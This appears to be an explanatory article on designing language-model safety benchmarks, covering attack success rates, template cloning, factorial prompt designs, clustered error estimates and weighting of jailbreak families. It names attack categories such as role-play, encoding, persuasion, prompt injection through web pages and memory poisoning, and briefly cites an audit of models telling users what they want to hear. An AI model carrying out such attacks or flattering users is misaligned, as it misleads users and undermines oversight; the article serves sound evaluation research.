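# Designing safety benchmarks that measure model behaviour rather than prompt templates

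## What safety benchmarks measure and how repeated templates mislead them

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts for language models and a method for scoring the answers. The prompts ask for things a model ought to refuse or at least handle with care, such as help with fraud or disinformation. Many also include a jailbreak, which is extra wording meant to get past the model's safety training. The headline result is usually the percentage of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that people routinely use this percentage to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a new defence has made a system safer.

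A safety benchmark's percentage score depends on both the model and how the prompts were constructed. If several hundred prompts share one template, much of the score may reflect that template.

### From seed request to score

The seed request is the plain harmful or risky request, before anyone adds attack wording, pressure or padding. For example, it might ask for a way to read a colleague's private e-mail. The benchmark's builder then adds an attack, such as a role-play frame that sets the request inside a piece of fiction. Attacks that work in the same way form an attack family, such as role-play, encoding or persuasion. A harmless example of the encoding family is a question about the capital of France written in Morse code.

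The builder may then add a pressure cue, which is text that gives the model a reason to bend a rule. The cue can express urgency, as when a library visitor says, "my train leaves in ten minutes, can we skip the form?" It can also be a claim of authority or a threatened loss.

The model responds to the finished prompt, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels the response safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts whose responses the judge labels unsafe. If the judge labels 180 of model A's responses and 108 of model B's unsafe on a hypothetical benchmark of 720 attack prompts, the rates are 25% and 15%, and B ranks as safer.

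Chouldechova and colleagues give a notation for this path. A transformation τ turns a seed request P into a new prompt τ(P), the system L produces a response to it, and the judge J returns 1 if that response is unsafe with respect to P and 0 if it is not. With one attack prompt for each of n seed requests, the attack success rate is the average:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

A safety benchmark's score is meant to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds across a whole distribution of harmful requests, under stated conditions and by the criteria an ideal expert would apply. The benchmark's prompts represent that distribution, and a judge takes the expert's place. Either can be a poor substitute. Surface wording can sway judges, for example. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew a model judge's preferences by up to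 98%.

Some benchmarks replace the yes-or-no label with a graded one. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores each response as (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2, where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a response that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing. The paper uses a graded score because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so many apparent successes contained little that an attacker could use.

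A safety score also depends on how many times each prompt is run. Most safety benchmarks take one response per prompt, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), so a model that occasionally complies can look the same as one that always refuses. A model that complies with a prompt one time in ten will pass a single trial 90% of the time, but over twenty independent trials it has an 88% chance of complying at least once. Papers may call both the one-shot rate and the best-of-twenty rate "attack success rate", even though they measure different things.

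### Where clones come from

A template is a fixed frame of text into which different seed requests are inserted. A harmless example is "Write a polite letter to my landlord about ___", where the blank could be filled with "a leaking tap", "a broken boiler" or "a missing key". Template cloning means filling a benchmark with many prompts that share a template and differ only in the seed request.

Repeating attack templates is an easy way to make a small prompt set large. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies six fixed attack wordings to each of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used set, which gives 3,120 prompts. Because each wording appears 520 times, the larger set tests a respectable number of requests but only six cases of how models cope with attacks.

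Templates can still be useful, as long as nobody counts the variants of one request as independent evidence. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) make templates from harmful requests by replacing the harmful phrases with typed slots, then translate each template and refill the slots. They turn 200 seed requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, more than a thousand per seed, and state that the scale comes from varying each seed, not from collecting more seeds. They also fill the same slots with harmless phrases to check whether a model's refusals respond to the template or to the harmful content. In the related corpus they use for training, they assign each seed and all its variants to either the training or the test split, so no variant of a test request appears in the training data.

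### One recognised frame, hundreds of results

Suppose that 240 prompts in the invented 720-prompt benchmark share one role-play template, and that a model complies with 20% of the other 480, giving 96 unsafe responses. If safety training has taught the model to recognise the template, it refuses all 240 prompts that use it, and its attack success rate is 96 out of 720, or 13%. If the model doesn't recognise the template, it complies with all 240, and the rate is 336 out of 720, or 47%. The template alone accounts for this difference of 33 percentage points, because the model handles the other 480 prompts identically in both cases.

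The 240 prompts that share this template provide little more evidence about whether it works than a handful would, so their effective sample size is small. The resulting score can be wrong in either direction. It overstates a model's safety if the developer trained against a popular public template, and understates it if the developer missed that template.

All-or-nothing behaviour is the extreme case, and real models are less consistent. Neuwinger and colleagues compare two sets of variants that share seed requests and templates but differ mainly in what fills the slots. The first set uses generic phrases, and the second uses local names and references. The open model Apertus-70B-Instruct-2509 averaged 13% unsafe answers on the first set and 6% on the second. For the smaller Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509, the rate rose slightly, from 10.1% to 12.2%. The second set is smaller and more selective,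 so the inserts may not explain the whole difference. They probably still matter, and if they do, clones carry some information of their own. The amount may differ between models, which would make it hard to apply one standard discount to all of them.

### Features that travel with the template

Cloning prompts from a template also misleads readers about what causes a score. A template artefact is a part of the score that comes from the prompts' wording or format rather than from the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure. Similarly, if the right answer in a multiple-choice quiz is always the longest one, a pupil can get full marks without having read the book.

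Suppose every role-play prompt in the invented benchmark opens with a 300-token scene (a token is a word or a piece of one), while all the other prompts are about 50 tokens long. A model fails on 40% of the role-play prompts and 10% of the rest. The higher failure rate could be due to the role-play or to the length of the prompts. No statistical analysis of these data can separate the two, because the benchmark contains no short role-play prompts and no long prompts of any other kind.

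Stock phrases distort results in a similar way. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) report that AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard set, rely on overtly alarming stock phrases and contain many near-duplicates. They work for Labelbox, which sells data, so they have some interest in finding fault with free datasets, but their concern is sound. A model that refuses such a prompt may be reacting to the phrase, in which case the benchmark overstates its caution towards plainly worded requests.

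A similar pattern appears between whole benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to find out what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. In one analysis, sharing a score format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a model judge, predicted agreement better than testing the same concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. When they divided benchmarks only by whether they used a model judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and shared concept no longer predicted agreement. That analysis mixed refusal benchmarks with tests of reasoning and reading comprehension, so it is only partly evidence about safety. Still, one multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with the other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-text refusal benchmarks, as we would expect if the grouping reflected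 format.

Artefacts matter most when the prompts change. Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts used to train or tune a model or detector and the prompts it later receives. For example, a spelling checker tuned on newspapers faces distribution shift when it is used on text messages. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) contrasts two kinds of test set for a detector that flags prompts resembling known attacks. Two of its four test sets have fairly uniform attack patterns, close to templates, while the other two contain much more varied prompts, which make detection by resemblance harder. A good result on the two uniform sets would be weak evidence that the detector works on other prompts.

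### The 2025 critique and what followed

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that noise enters current safety evaluations at every stage, from collecting the prompts to judging the responses, and can at times make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

Small datasets give imprecise failure rates. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built has 313, of which they used 60 to check their scoring against human labellers. If a model fails on half of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. With 40 prompts, it runs from roughly 34% to 66%. If one model fails on 45% of 150 prompts and another fails on 55% of a separate 150, the difference misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When each paper picks its own subset, two published rates may not refer to the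 same requests. Near-duplicates like those Golchin and Wetter report make the uncertainty larger than these intervals show, because the intervals are calculated as if every prompt were an independent trial.

Benchmarks outside safety research have similar problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks. The review found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items were at hand, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists the textbook conditions, which are modest: items should be independent draws from some population or at least represent it, the test should be independent of the test-takers, and there should be enough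 items. Cloning items breaks the first condition, and training on the test prompts breaks the second.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge practical reasons for the present limits. The computing required is surely one of them. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, even though they capped each benchmark at 1,000 items.

A 2026 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning made a version of this critique and proposed guidelines for reducing noise and bias in later papers on attacks and defences. Newer benchmarks have paid some attention to variety. *LJ-Bench* (2026), which covers crimes under United States law, reports more diverse prompts than AdvBench on two measures, though its creators chose the measures and made the comparison themselves. Differences in set-up also persist. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks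 and found that only 39% of the code repositories ran without modification, so research groups that patch the code in their own ways may end up running different tests. New papers in 2026 were still taking seed requests from AdvBench, including its repeated prompts.

### Estimating a rate and ranking models

A safety benchmark can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. A regulator may want to know the rate at which a model gives unsafe help, whereas a company choosing between two models needs to know only which is safer.

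If the judge misses a fifth of all unsafe responses, whichever model wrote them, model A's 25% in the invented benchmark becomes 20% and model B's 15% becomes 12%. Both rates are wrong, but the ranking is unchanged. If the judge is perfect but model B's developer trained against the template behind 240 of the prompts, only B benefits, and it can rank ahead of a model that is safer on all the other prompts. Measuring a rate therefore requires checking that the prompts represent the requests of interest and that the judge is accurate on average. When the goal is to rank models, the check is whether any feature of the prompts or the judge favours some models over others.

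The statistics differ too. If the 720 prompts were independent, an observed rate of 25% would carry an interval of about 22% to 28%, and a rival at 23% would sit comfortably inside it. But both models answered the same prompts, so it is possible to compare them one prompt at a time. If they disagree on just 14 prompts, and the first model fails on all 14, the order is fairly secure. If they disagree on 200, split 107 to 93, the two-point gap is the same and the order is close to a coin toss. (If the 14 prompts all share a template, the comparison is back to something like a single observation.)

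Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates from different studies. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They draw a parallel with a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one, a flaw that no sample size could fix.

Even a correct ranking holds only for a certain kind of prompt. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same stated concept often rank models differently. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was often near zero or negative. They don't attribute this to poor construction, since "refusal" may cover several distinct behaviours. Neuwinger and colleagues report a case where the ranking reverses. On the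 200 original English requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate was 0% for the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and 13% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On the templated variants in other languages, it averaged 13.7% for Olmo and 5.3% for Llama.

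## Planning the prompt set: factors, cells and independent prompts

A benchmark's builder can prevent many of these problems by deciding, before writing any prompts, which features will vary and in what combinations. A factor is a feature that the builder varies on purpose, such as length, and its levels are its values, such as short, medium and long. The standard layout is a crossed design, also called a full factorial design, which includes every combination of the factors' levels.

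The hypothetical 720-prompt benchmark has three factors, with 6, 4 and 3 levels. Crossing them gives 72 cells, and the builder writes 10 prompts for each.

| Factor | Levels | Prompts per level |
|---|---|---|
| Attack family | Six, including role-play, encoding and persuasion | 120 |
| Pressure condition | None, urgency, authority, threatened loss | 180 |
| Length band | Short, medium, long | 240 |

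Ten prompts are too few to judge a single cell. If two of the ten attacks succeed, the 95% interval for that cell's rate runs from about 3% to 56%. The benefit of crossing is that every prompt contributes to all three comparisons. The role-play and encoding families each have 120 prompts with the same mix of pressure and length, so a different mix can't explain a gap between them. (Equal numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but how much each family should count in the overall score is a separate decision.)

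### Separating the effects

In the earlier example, all the role-play prompts were long and all the others were short, and the model failed on 40% and 10% of them respectively. Suppose the builder adds the two missing combinations and gets these attack success rates:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Other attacks | 10% | 25% |
| Role-play | 20% | 40% |

Length adds 15 points for other attacks and 20 for role-play, so its main effect, the average of the two, is 17.5 points. Role-play adds 10 points to short prompts and 15 to long ones, so its main effect is 12.5 points. The two main effects together account for the original gap of 30 points. The full table also shows an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Length adds 5 points more for role-play than for other attacks.

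Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used crossing in *SameFact* to separate the effects of two features of a safety test for models that act through software tools. They changed one safety-relevant fact in a scenario and measured how much the model's choice changed. The fact had less influence when the model could choose its next action freely than when it could only take one proposed action or stop. These two set-ups differed both in how they framed the decision and in which actions they allowed, so the researchers crossed framing with allowed actions, using the same 300 pairs of scenarios in all four combinations. Framing the choice as a safety checkpoint increased the fact's influence in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. The effect of the allowed actions varied between models in both size and direction.

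With more than two factors, it helps to look at interactions pair by pair. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crosses format, persona and urgency at three levels each, which gives 27 conditions. It measures interaction by subtracting the baseline and the three separate effects from the result with all three constraints. The remainder combines any pairwise interactions with the three-way one, so it can't show whether, say, urgency matters more under one format than another.

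A design can also include a factor whose effect is not the main question. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) includes prompt length as a factor in an experiment on role instructions, both to keep length from distorting the results for those instructions and to measure its effect on answer quality and cost. Length has a similar purpose in the invented benchmark, where neutral filler text can move a short attack into a longer length band.

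### Impossible and unnatural cells

Some combinations of factors don't work. An encoded request may be too long for the short band, and a persuasion attack that appeals to authority can't go in the no-pressure condition. If the builder forces a prompt into such a cell, the text may be so odd that the model reacts to the oddness. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 cases in each of six attack families, reports that the empty cells in its construction grid are mainly implausible combinations.

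The builder can sometimes fill an empty cell by redefining the levels, for instance by raising the upper limit of the short band until every family has prompts that fit within it. Otherwise the cell should stay empty, and comparisons should use only the cells that the families share. Suppose that every family succeeds on 10% of short prompts, 20% of medium ones and 30% of long ones, but encoding has no short prompts. Encoding then averages 25% and the other families 20%, although all the families are equally effective at any given length. If the builder compares them only on medium and long prompts, every family averages 25%.

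A design can still be useful when some combinations are missing. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) covers 167 configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering. Although the grid is incomplete, all 22 main effects and all 28 two-way interactions can be estimated. Its cells hold between one and seven runs, which makes some interaction estimates less precise. Where a rule excludes most combinations, a builder can search for a nearly balanced selection. *TCARD* (2026) does this for prompts that must contain exactly 3 of 15 optional components, and selects 21 of the 455 possible combinations.

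### When a fraction of the grid is enough

A fractional design omits cells on purpose. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studies small language models with five design features, each either on or off. Testing all 32 combinations would have meant training a model for each one, so the study used a balanced set of 16. This set separates the five main effects and ten pairwise interactions from each other, but it mixes each main effect with the joint interaction of the other four features, and each pairwise interaction with that of the other three. The results are easy to interpret only if those higher-order interactions are small.

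Smaller fractions can be misleading. Suppose a builder has three on-off features, role-play, urgency and extra length, and tests four of the eight combinations: each feature alone and all three together. Suppose also that role-play has no effect, and that urgency raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, but only in long prompts. The three single-feature cells then score 10% and the combined cell scores 30%. The two cells with role-play average 20% and the two without it average 10%, so role-play appears to add 10 points, although the difference comes from the interaction between urgency and length.

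Testing only a fraction of the cells suits screening, where the aim is to find promising candidates for a later test. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes one such trial, ENACT, which tested 32 of 64 combinations of six changes to feedback reports for health workers. There is little need for a fraction in the invented benchmark, because 72 cells are manageable and the benchmark is partly meant to measure the interactions between attack, pressure and length. If the builder added eight languages and two answer formats, the grid would grow to 1,152 cells, and a fraction would start to make sense.

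### How shared templates shrink the sample

A crossed design balances the prompts but doesn't make them independent. The builder could fill all 72 cells from only 12 templates, two per family, by varying the seed request, the pressure cue and the padding. Each template would then supply 60 prompts.

The usual measure of dependence between prompts that share a template is the intraclass correlation, r, the share of the variance in results that lies between templates. When r = 0, prompts from the same template are no more alike in their results than any others, and when r = 1, prompts from the same template either all succeed or all fail. If the overall attack success rate is 20%, r = 0.2 means that the success rates for individual templates have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

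Let each result have variance σ². The sum of m results from one template then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², because each result is correlated with the m − 1 others. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the template's average:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1) × r]

The term in square brackets is the design effect. It comes from survey sampling, where people in the same village or household tend to give similar answers. The number of prompts divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate. For the 720 prompts, with r = 0.2 and a success rate of 20%, the figures are:

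| Prompt set | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 independent prompts | 1 | 720 | ±2.9 points |
| 144 templates of 5 prompts | 1.8 | 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 12 templates of 60 prompts | 12.8 | 56 | ±10.5 points |

Anyone who ignores the clustering will report the 2.9-point margin for all three sets. Writing more prompts from the same 12 templates hardly helps. Doubling the set to 1,440 prompts raises the effective sample size from 56 to 58, and adding more prompts can never raise it above 12 / 0.2 = 60.

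The loss is more serious for comparisons between families. If each family's 120 prompts come from 24 templates, they give about as much information as 67 independent prompts, and a 20% success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If they come from only two templates, they give about as much information as 9 independent prompts, and the margin grows to about 26 points. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, reports that one attack category's advantage over another can reverse when a single method is excluded.

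With 144 templates, the builder can also put each template's five prompts in five different cells, so that every cell draws on ten templates. If two templates filled a whole cell, their quirks could be mistaken for an effect of that cell's pressure or length.

### How large the correlation is in practice

r = 0.2 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.74 among school maths problems made from the same template, but about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software repository. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance questions generated from shared rules, the correlation averaged 0.90. None of these figures is for jailbreak templates. If r were 0.74 in the invented benchmark, the margin would be 5.8 points with 144 templates and about 19.5 with 12.

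Qiu also tested whether the design effect predicts the real loss of precision, by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 maths problems and scoring one small model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The 95% intervals, calculated as if the problems were independent, were about 13.5 points wide in both cases. With 10 templates, they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

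Qiu then estimated r from a pilot on 15 other source questions and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets with shared templates. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, however, coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Benchmarks that report a best-of-many attack success rate may have the same problem.

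Qiu recommends planning with earlier results on the same benchmark, or with a pilot that has several problems from each of at least 15 sources. The pilot and the main evaluation should not share sources. The textbook formula needs a correction when the builder draws a large share of a limited pool of templates. Without this correction, the formula underestimated by 13% to 21% the relative penalty for concentrating the maths problems.

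### Seed requests form clusters too

Results also cluster by seed request. A model may comply with a mild request under almost any attack and refuse a shocking one every time. Suppose the invented benchmark has 120 seed requests and uses each one once in every family. All the families then face the same requests, which makes them easier to compare, but each request supplies six correlated results. If the correlation within a seed request is 0.1, and no two prompts share both a template and a seed request, the two sources of clustering add up:

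1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.3

The 720 prompts now give about as much information as 313 independent prompts, and the margin of error at a 20% success rate is 4.4 points. The builder could instead use each of 10 seed requests in all 72 cells. That would match the cells perfectly, but the design effect from the seed requests alone would be 8.1, leaving an effective sample size of 89.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as if they were independent. The paper acknowledges that these responses gave only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and that its published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. Its main effects kept the same direction after the correction.

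### Estimating the error from the results

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the design effect to safety prompts but warns that the effective sample size is an approximation and shouldn't be used in an exact binomial interval. The approximation is good enough for planning, and once the results are in, the builder can estimate the error directly from them.

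Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Score each unsafe response as 1 and each safe one as 0, subtract the overall rate from every score, and add up the differences within each template. Then square these totals, sum the squares over all templates, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over templates (Σ within template (score − overall rate))²]

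At an overall rate of 20%, a template with one unsafe response in five has a total of 0 and adds nothing to the sum. A template with five unsafe responses in five has a total of 4 and adds 16, compared with 3.2 if its prompts were counted separately.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both kinds of error for the company's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into several languages, the ratio was 1.88. On the reading test RACE-H it was only 1.10, so clustering doesn't always make much difference.

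The cluster bootstrap gets an interval by resampling whole clusters. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models defend people against manipulation, uses it on 20 families of related scenarios. Each round draws 20 families at random with replacement, keeps every variant in them, and recalculates the score. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. In the invented benchmark, each round would draw 24 templates from each attack family, which keeps each attack family at 120 prompts.

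The builder can repeat the procedure with seed requests as the clusters. Chen and colleagues similarly resampled first by scenario pair and then by 43 families of construction templates. In the invented benchmark, neither run alone would capture the error from both templates and seed requests. A standard solution is to add the two clustered variances and subtract the unclustered one, as long as no two prompts share both a template and a seed request.

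No formula can make up for having very few templates. When Qiu's maths sets had only 10 templates, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes bootstrap intervals as erratic when samples are small and rates are very high or low. Low compliance rates are common for well-defended models, and if a model never complies, every resample gives 0% and the interval has zero width.

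All these methods require knowing which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers the groups from similarity in meaning when nobody has labelled them. Someone building a new benchmark can instead record each prompt's template and seed request.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Comparing two models on the same prompts needs its own error estimate. Suppose model A fails on 25% of the 720 prompts and model B on 20%. If they had answered separate sets of independent prompts, the 5-point gap would have a margin of error of 4.3 points. If they instead answered the same prompts, with A alone failing on 48 and B alone on 12, Miller's paired method calculates the error from the difference on each prompt, and the margin falls to 2.1 points.

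That calculation still treats the prompts as independent. Applying the clustered formula to the differences gives a margin of 1.9 points if the 60 disagreements all fall in different templates, and 4.1 points if 45 of them come from nine templates on which A always fails and B never does. The models' individual scores are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to work out the right margin.

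The design effect for a single score can therefore be badly wrong for a comparison. *Who Gets Named* (2026) analyses 120 prompts that four models each answered five times. Clustering by prompt reduces the 2,400 responses to an effective 407 for estimating a rate. But the shared prompts make comparisons between the models more precise, and the paper notes that the usual correction would go in the wrong direction. Bootstraps can keep this advantage by using the same random draws for every model, as *Beyond Detection* and *MisleadQA* (2026) do. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

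Whether clustering changes a ranking depends on the benchmark. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares models' research ideas, clustering widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. In *DiagnosticIQ*, clustering increased the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the benchmark could no longer separate its top three models.

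Clustering is also easy to miss in paired data. Tian and colleagues compared safety instructions with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two conditions give different results. One set of instructions reduced harmful outcomes from 124 to 76 in 3,000 paired runs. But those runs came from 600 cases, each given to five models, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the test implies.

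Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts a comparison needs. If two models disagree on one prompt in twelve, about 720 independent prompts are enough to detect a 3-point gap four times out of five. The invented benchmark would just reach that standard if its prompts were independent. If the disagreements cluster by template, it will need more templates or will reliably detect only larger gaps.

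## Balancing attack families

Even if every attack family in the hypothetical benchmark has the same number of prompts, its designers still have to decide what counts as one family and how much weight each family gets. Either decision can change which model ranks as safer.

### Defining families by mechanism

An attack's mechanism is how it gets past a model's safeguards, and its hazard is the kind of harm requested, such as fraud. A story can contain any hazardous request, and a request for help with fraud can be written as a story, in Morse code or in plain English. If a benchmark lists role-play, encoding and fraud as three families, a role-played request for help with fraud belongs to two of them. A high failure rate in the fraud family could then be due to the hazard or to the mechanisms used in its prompts.

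*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by mechanism, separately from hazard. The benchmark comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and covers 11 hazards. The attack taxonomy has four broad families, eight categories and 17 narrower types. The eight categories, which include role-play, encoding and direct attempts to override instructions, are the nearest equivalent to the invented benchmark's six families.

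SafeClawBench, which Tian and colleagues built for models that act through software tools, uses several criteria to sort attacks into six families. Three families describe where a malicious instruction comes from: the user, an outside document such as a web page, or a tool's output. The others are poisoning the model's memory, extracting protected information from it, and exploiting an ambiguous request. An instruction on a web page that makes the model save a false memory fits both the outside-document and memory-poisoning families. Tian and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and call the six groups "reporting families". They are useful for organising results, but a difference in results between two families can't be attributed to a single cause.

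### Attacks that fit more than one family

A prompt that sets up a role-play scene and also encodes the request will count toward two quotas unless it has a single label. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to the one narrow type that matches its dominant mechanism.

When attacks combine a fictional scene with a coded request, a builder could find the dominant mechanism by removing the scene from some prompts and the code from others, and seeing which change lowers the success rate more. The answer may differ between models, because a code helps an attacker only if the model can read it. The builder should therefore settle the family labels before testing the models that the benchmark will rank. If neither mechanism dominates, a separate family for combined attacks is better than forcing them into one of the two.

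Attack families are easier to analyse with several labels than with one. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) tests tool-using models in conversations that average 14.7 turns. It labels each of its 22 attack families on six axes: source, target, mechanism, timing, harm and what the attacker knows. A family can have several labels on the same axis. User messages are a source of attack in 13 families, the environment in six, tools in five and memory in four, which makes 28 source labels for 22 families. These labels let a researcher measure how a model handles attacks that arrive through tools, for example. They are a poor basis for an average, because a family with two sources would count twice.

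### Equal, frequency-based and severity-based quotas

Equal quotas let the builder compare all the families with the same precision without knowing how common each attack is. At a 20% success rate, 120 independent prompts give each family a margin of error of 7.2 points. Every family also has enough prompts for the builder to hold out any one family entirely in later tests.

The weakness of equal quotas is that the score depends on how the builder divides attacks into families. If the builder starts with six families, splits role-play into fiction and games, and gives the resulting seven equal weight, role-play's share of the score rises from 17% to 29%, although the attacks are the same.

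Frequency-based quotas match the mix of attacks that a deployed model receives. They suit an operator or regulator who wants to know how often attacks succeed in practice. But the data are hard to get, since companies rarely share their logs and the logs show only the attacks that someone recognised. The mix also changes, because attackers move to whatever works. A family that makes up 5% of real attacks would get 36 of the 720 prompts, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If that family started to succeed, it would soon make up more than 5% of attacks, and the benchmark would provide little information about it.

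Severity-based quotas put more prompts where a failure would do the most harm. This makes sense when the type of attack affects the harm. A poisoned memory can influence a model's behaviour in later sessions, while a single bad answer can't. In ordinary chat, severity depends mostly on the seed request, because instructions for a weapon are about as dangerous whether the request came in a story or in code. The attack still has some effect, since Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks can make the answers less useful. A builder who cares about severity should usually weight the seed requests. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and two experts could reasonably disagree by a factor of ten.

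The number of prompts in a family doesn't have to determine its weight. If each family f has a weight w_f, and the weights add up to 1, the overall rate is:

Overall rate = Σ w_f × ASR_f

When the families have similar success rates and the prompts are independent, the effective sample size of this weighted average is 1 / Σ(w_f² / n_f), where n_f is the number of prompts in the family. Suppose half of all real attacks use role-play and the other five families account for 10% each. Applying those weights to six quotas of 120 prompts gives an effective sample size of 400, and the margin of error at a 20% success rate rises from 2.9 points to 3.9. Writing 360 role-play prompts and 72 for each of the other five families instead keeps the overall margin at 2.9 points, but raises the margin for each of those five families from 7.2 points to 9.2.

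Equal quotas with separately stated weights are usually the better choice. The extra point of uncertainty is a modest drawback compared with being able to recalculate the score when the mix of attacks changes or a reader prefers different weights. Any smaller subset of the benchmark needs to keep the same quotas or weights.

### When the mix decides the ranking

The choice of weights can determine which of two models ranks as safer. Suppose model A fails on 10% of role-play prompts and 60% of encoded ones, while model B fails on 25% of both.

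| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10% | 25% |
| Encoding | 60% | 25% |
| Average, 80% role-play and 20% encoding | 20% | 25% |
| Average, 50% of each | 35% | 25% |

Model A ranks as safer when encoding attacks make up 20% of the prompts, and model B ranks as safer when they make up 50%. The order changes at 30%, where the average attack success rate is 25% for both models. An attacker who can choose the family would use encoding against model A and succeed 60% of the time, so a buyer worried about determined attackers should prefer model B whichever mix the benchmark uses.

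Benchmark reports should show the result and margin of error for each family beside any average. Asif and colleagues break down their results by mechanism because a model that resists gradual pressure can still be vulnerable to harmful combinations of tool actions. Readers can also use the results for each family to see how far the ranking depends on the weights used in the average. If one model has a lower failure rate than another in every family, no set of weights can reverse their order.

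Published averages often don't state how they weight attack families. A macro average weights each family's success rate equally. A micro average divides total successes by total attempts, so families with more attempts have more influence. The two averages are equal when every family has the same number of attempts.

They can be very different in practice. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared two methods of safety training, ThinkSafe and their own method, OPSA. They used four attacks from HarmBench on 159 harmful requests, or "behaviours". One attack has 113 human-written templates. With three responses to each, that makes 339 attempts per behaviour, while two of the other attacks have only three. These are the success rates for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with both kinds of average calculated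 from them:

| Attack | Attempts per behaviour | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates | 339 | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Persuasion | 15 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 3 | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Automated search | 3 | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| Macro average | | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Micro average | | 25.4% | 30.3% |

OPSA looks safer than ThinkSafe on the macro average but less safe on the micro average, where human-written templates account for 94% of the weight. Fu and colleagues report the four attacks separately, so their results don't depend on how the attacks are weighted.

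### How published benchmarks balance their attacks

SafeClawBench includes an equal number of cases from each attack family. Tian and colleagues describe it as a stress test rather than a sample that reflects how common attacks are. Without extra safety instructions, the five models they tested failed 9.0% to 44.2% of the 600 cases. These rates can be used to compare the models, but not to estimate how often attacks succeed in deployment.

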